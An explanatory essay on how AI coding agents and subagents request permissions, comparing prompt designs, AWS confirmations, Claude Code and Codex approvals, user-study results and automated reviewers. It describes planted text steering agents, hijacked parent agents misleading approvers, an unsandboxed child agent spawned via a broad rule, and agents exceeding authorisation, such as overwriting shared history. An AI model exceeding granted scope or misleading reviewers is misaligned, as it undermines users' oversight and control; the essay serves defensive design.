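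The person asked has to be entitled to grant everything in A. They needn't hold those permissions themselves; for example, a Kubernetes team leader with `bind` can hand out roles they don't have. But if any developer could approve an agent that reads customer data, the prompt would be another way to bypass the ceiling. In the 2013 compiler notes, the question goes to the account owner, which avoids this problem.

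### What the request should show

The person first needs to see what the child gains over its parent:

G = P(child) \ P(parent)

If a child program would have no permissions that its parent lacks, the system has no reason to ask. Otherwise the person needs to know what the extra permissions are, how long they last, and whose instruction led to the request.

Take the agent that summarises a project folder and can't send mail. It wants to create a helper called `notifier` that can. A poor request would be:

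> Start subagent "notifier" to finish the task?
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

A good request for the same child would be:

> The summariser wants to start a helper called "notifier".
>
> New permission: send one email, to alice@example.com, with summary.txt attached. The summariser can't send email.
>
> Ends: after one message, or at 18:00 today.
>
> Your instruction: "Send Alice the summary when it's ready" (14:05).
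>
> Allow once / Refuse

The poor request doesn't mention email. It gives a name and a purpose, both of which the parent may have written, and an option to permanently approve something it doesn't describe.

The harness should fill in the permission request from its own records, because a hijacked parent would supply a reassuring explanation. Those records show which messages came from the user, but working out which of them led to the request can take judgement. A cautious approach is to quote the user's latest instruction and let the person compare it with the request. If planted text in a document had prompted a request to send an email, the person would see that the quoted instruction didn't involve sending anything.

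*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone and letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A person who refuses the email to Alice might mean "use a different address" or "don't send email", and if the agent acts on the wrong meaning, the person will soon get another request.

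### Two confirmations from AWS

If a template contains IAM resources, such as users, roles or policies, CloudFormation rejects the request unless the user acknowledges them. The user does this by ticking a box in AWS's web console or, on the command line, by adding the option `CAPABILITY_IAM` (`CAPABILITY_NAMED_IAM` if the template names those resources itself). "Capability" here means only this acknowledgement.

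CloudFormation's required acknowledgement warns someone who has downloaded a web server template and doesn't expect it to create identities. But the acknowledgement is the same whether the role can read one file or administer the whole account. AWS recommends reviewing the template's permissions first, but CloudFormation can't check whether anyone has. Once a developer puts the acknowledgement option in a deployment script, later deployments run without asking anyone.

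The AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK) lets developers describe their servers and permissions in an ordinary programming language, and generates a CloudFormation template from the description. By default, its deploy command compares the new template with the deployed one and asks for confirmation if the change broadens permissions or opens network access. It prints a table of the permission statements that the deployment would add or remove. A new row might contain:

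| Resource | Effect | Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports storage | Allow | Read objects | The summary function's role |

The developer then answers yes or no. A stricter setting asks about any change to permissions, and another turns the question off. If the deployment needs approval and nobody is at a terminal to give it, the CDK stops. The CDK automatically gives CloudFormation the required acknowledgements, so in practice the table replaces the tick box.

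| What the person can see | CloudFormation | CDK |
|---|---|---|
| That the template contains identities or permissions | Yes | Yes, if they have changed |
| Which permissions | Only by reading the template | Yes, but it lists ready-made policies by name |
| What the new permissions exceed | No | The previous deployment's |
| How long they last | No | No |
| Whose instruction led to the change | No | No |

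The CDK's prompt is much better, but it makes a different comparison from the one a privilege ceiling needs:

CDK: P(new deployment) \ P(previous deployment)

Ceiling: P(child) \ P(parent)

The CDK therefore doesn't prompt for approval when a developer with few permissions changes the code of a function that already has an administrator role. The change gives the developer the role's authority without altering the permission statements.

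### How coding agents ask

Coding agents usually ask a person for approval when a child tries to act, rather than when the parent creates the child. The person therefore sees a concrete action, but may get a long series of prompts.

In Claude Code, a typical prompt for a shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a choice of answers. The user can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. Some prompts also offer to switch to `auto` mode. The user can attach a note to a one-time approval or a refusal, for example to say what the agent should do instead.

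In Claude Code, a lasting approval for a shell command applies to future sessions in the same repository, while one for editing files ends with the session. Anthropic says Claude Code offers a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. That is a good rule, but it offers little protection for a command such as `npm test`, because an agent can change what the command does by editing `package.json`.

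According to OpenAI (2026), Codex users can approve an action once, approve that type of action for the session, or write permanent rules. Some of these rules are far too broad. While examining its own staff's use of Codex, OpenAI found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex without a sandbox or approvals. The rule therefore let a restricted parent create an unrestricted child at any time.

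#### Requests from subagents

Claude Code and Codex both show subagents' approval requests in the main session. Claude Code names the subagent that made the request, and the user can refuse one action without stopping the subagent. Codex labels the request with the conversation it came from, and the user can press a key to open that conversation before answering, which helps them find the reason for the request. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a prompt that shows which permissions the subagent would gain that its parent lacks.

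In an unattended Codex session, silence counts as a refusal, so the child's action fails and the parent can try something else.

Claude Code treats lasting approvals in a way that users might not expect. When the user gives one to a background subagent, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation, according to Anthropic. Suppose a `deployer` subagent asks to upload code and the user allows this for the rest of the session. If E is what both agents could do without asking, the result is

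Before: P(parent) = P(child) = E

After: P(parent) = P(child) = E ∪ {upload code}

The child still has no more permissions than its parent, but only because the parent gained the new permission too. The user may have trusted `deployer` because it had a narrow task, but now a main agent that reads web pages can also upload code without asking.

To keep the permission with the `deployer` subagent, the user has to approve each upload separately, which means more prompts. An approval that lasted for the session but applied only to `deployer` would limit the permission in the same way with fewer prompts.

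### How well people judge requests

Research on phones gave early reason to doubt that asking a person is an effective safeguard. In 2012, Android listed all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. A minority did notice and understand the warnings, but the list did little to protect most people.

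Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier article. Most requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

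The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automated review the default. Neither point easily explains why testers did worse as they saw more prompts.

#### Careful reviewers of code

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

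Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could explain part of the difference. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

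The survey relies on developers' own reports and can't show how many of the approvals were mistakes. Salerno and colleagues ran a separate survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests: 47.7% believed they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One of the 18 people the researchers interviewed said of subagents' activities that "you can't really perceive that".

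*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command without its effects on files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

#### An experiment with plain-language requests

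Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested clearer requests on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every request described the action in ordinary language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. The experiment compared three arrangements:

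| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and passes the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules did worst mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 individually.

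People blocked far more here than in Anthropic's experiment. Plain language may have helped, and so may the number of questionable requests, which was seven in 18 instead of one in a long run of ordinary commands. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were also harmless enough that a reasonable person might welcome them.

The second arrangement helps test whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person and removed only prompts for other actions, yet people blocked slightly fewer of those seven than when they had to approve everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions. But it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself to improve decisions.

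### Automated reviewers

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they couldn't see into or control much. Codex and Claude Code both have such a reviewer, a separate model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

Codex's auto-review considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough evidence that the user authorised it, and the reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

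Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including starting a subagent. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that leaving these out prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps most planted text away from it. The classifier also doesn't see the short description that a person sees above a command, so a parent agent can't use that description to mislead it as it could a person.

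Inside a subagent's conversation, the parent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore adds a check when the parent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for. This check is an automated version of the last line in the good request above.

#### How often they are wrong

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests at OpenAI to leave the sandbox. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3% of attacks that used planted text to try to run code, steal secrets or upload data. They warn that people have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee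 security.

In the earlier of Anthropic's two articles, Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In the later experiment, paid testers mostly approved the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

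Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks through planted text succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer.

An independent study found much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of actions that fell outside the permitted scope. They also blocked some permitted actions, and the study found no statistically significant evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from those outside the scope.

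The main reason was that nobody had told them the scope. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted but didn't say that this meant only the user's own files. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the relevant rule appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. The reviewer couldn't have known the rule, though a person seeing the same prompt might have.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the scope, such as permission to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and a component called auth. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

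| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, without and with the scope | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger model didn't reliably help. When the researchers gave one to Claude Code's reviewer, it missed only one of 24 forbidden actions, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The agents themselves also behaved better when the scope was stated. Each repeated all 128 tasks, and none proposed a forbidden action.

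These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%. Anyone can recognize a clearly dangerous command, but deleting a colleague's old files looks the same as deleting one's own. The added sentences came from the test's answers, so real users would probably state the scope less completely.

#### Whether this still counts as asking a person

With an automated reviewer, a person doesn't see new permissions before they take effect unless the reviewer passes the question on. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

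The Codex app lists each review and its outcome, which helps an auditor afterwards. But the person's real decision was to turn the reviewer on or leave it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code sessions in a terminal or Visual Studio Code have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Many users will therefore never have decided on any particular permission.

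The reviewer is more accurately described as a second program that can grant permissions. It may well make better decisions than a tired person, and Anthropic's experiment suggests it does for obvious dangers. But it can also be a confused deputy if an agent or planted text leads it to approve something the user didn't want.

### Fewer, better prompts or a hard cap

A hard cap works whether or not anyone is paying attention. If a child can't send mail, its hundredth attempt fails just like its first. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they were most careful. Showing fewer prompts might keep users about that careful, but that would be a poor defence for anything they must not lose.

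The evidence for better prompts is more promising but less direct. Users reject many plans, developers who inspect changes are more careful with some actions, and Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unrequested actions when they decided on each one. But none of these studies tested a prompt that shows which permissions a child program would have that its parent lacks.

A cap blocks the payment agent and the password program along with the attack, and people often remove limits they find too restrictive. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Codex users wrote rules allowing every command that begins with `python`, which can run almost anything. Asking a person to approve one narrow exception is safer than using that mode or such a broad rule.

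The two remedies work better together. Write M for the most that an administrator will allow under any circumstances. Then

P(child) ⊆ (P(parent) ∪ A) ∩ M

A mistaken approval can add to A but can't go beyond M. If M allows email only to company addresses, someone who approves the wrong request might let a contract go to the wrong colleague, but not to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI uses a version of this for its own staff. Administrators allow some internet addresses, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones, and users can't override those settings. Administrators also limit Codex to two sandbox modes, but auto-review can still approve individual commands to run outside the sandbox.

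One request when a program creates a helper could cover everything in G for the whole task, as in the `notifier` example, though sensitive actions such as payments may still need their own prompts. The request would have to set specific limits, because approving "send email" once for an hour's work could be worse than reviewing ten messages individually.

The cap could also include the scope statements that Yang and colleagues added. An ordinary program can check whether a file is in the development area, belongs to alex and is part of auth, provided it has reliable records of all three. The system would not need to ask anyone about requests within that scope, and a request to delete anyone else's files would be unusual enough to justify a prompt.
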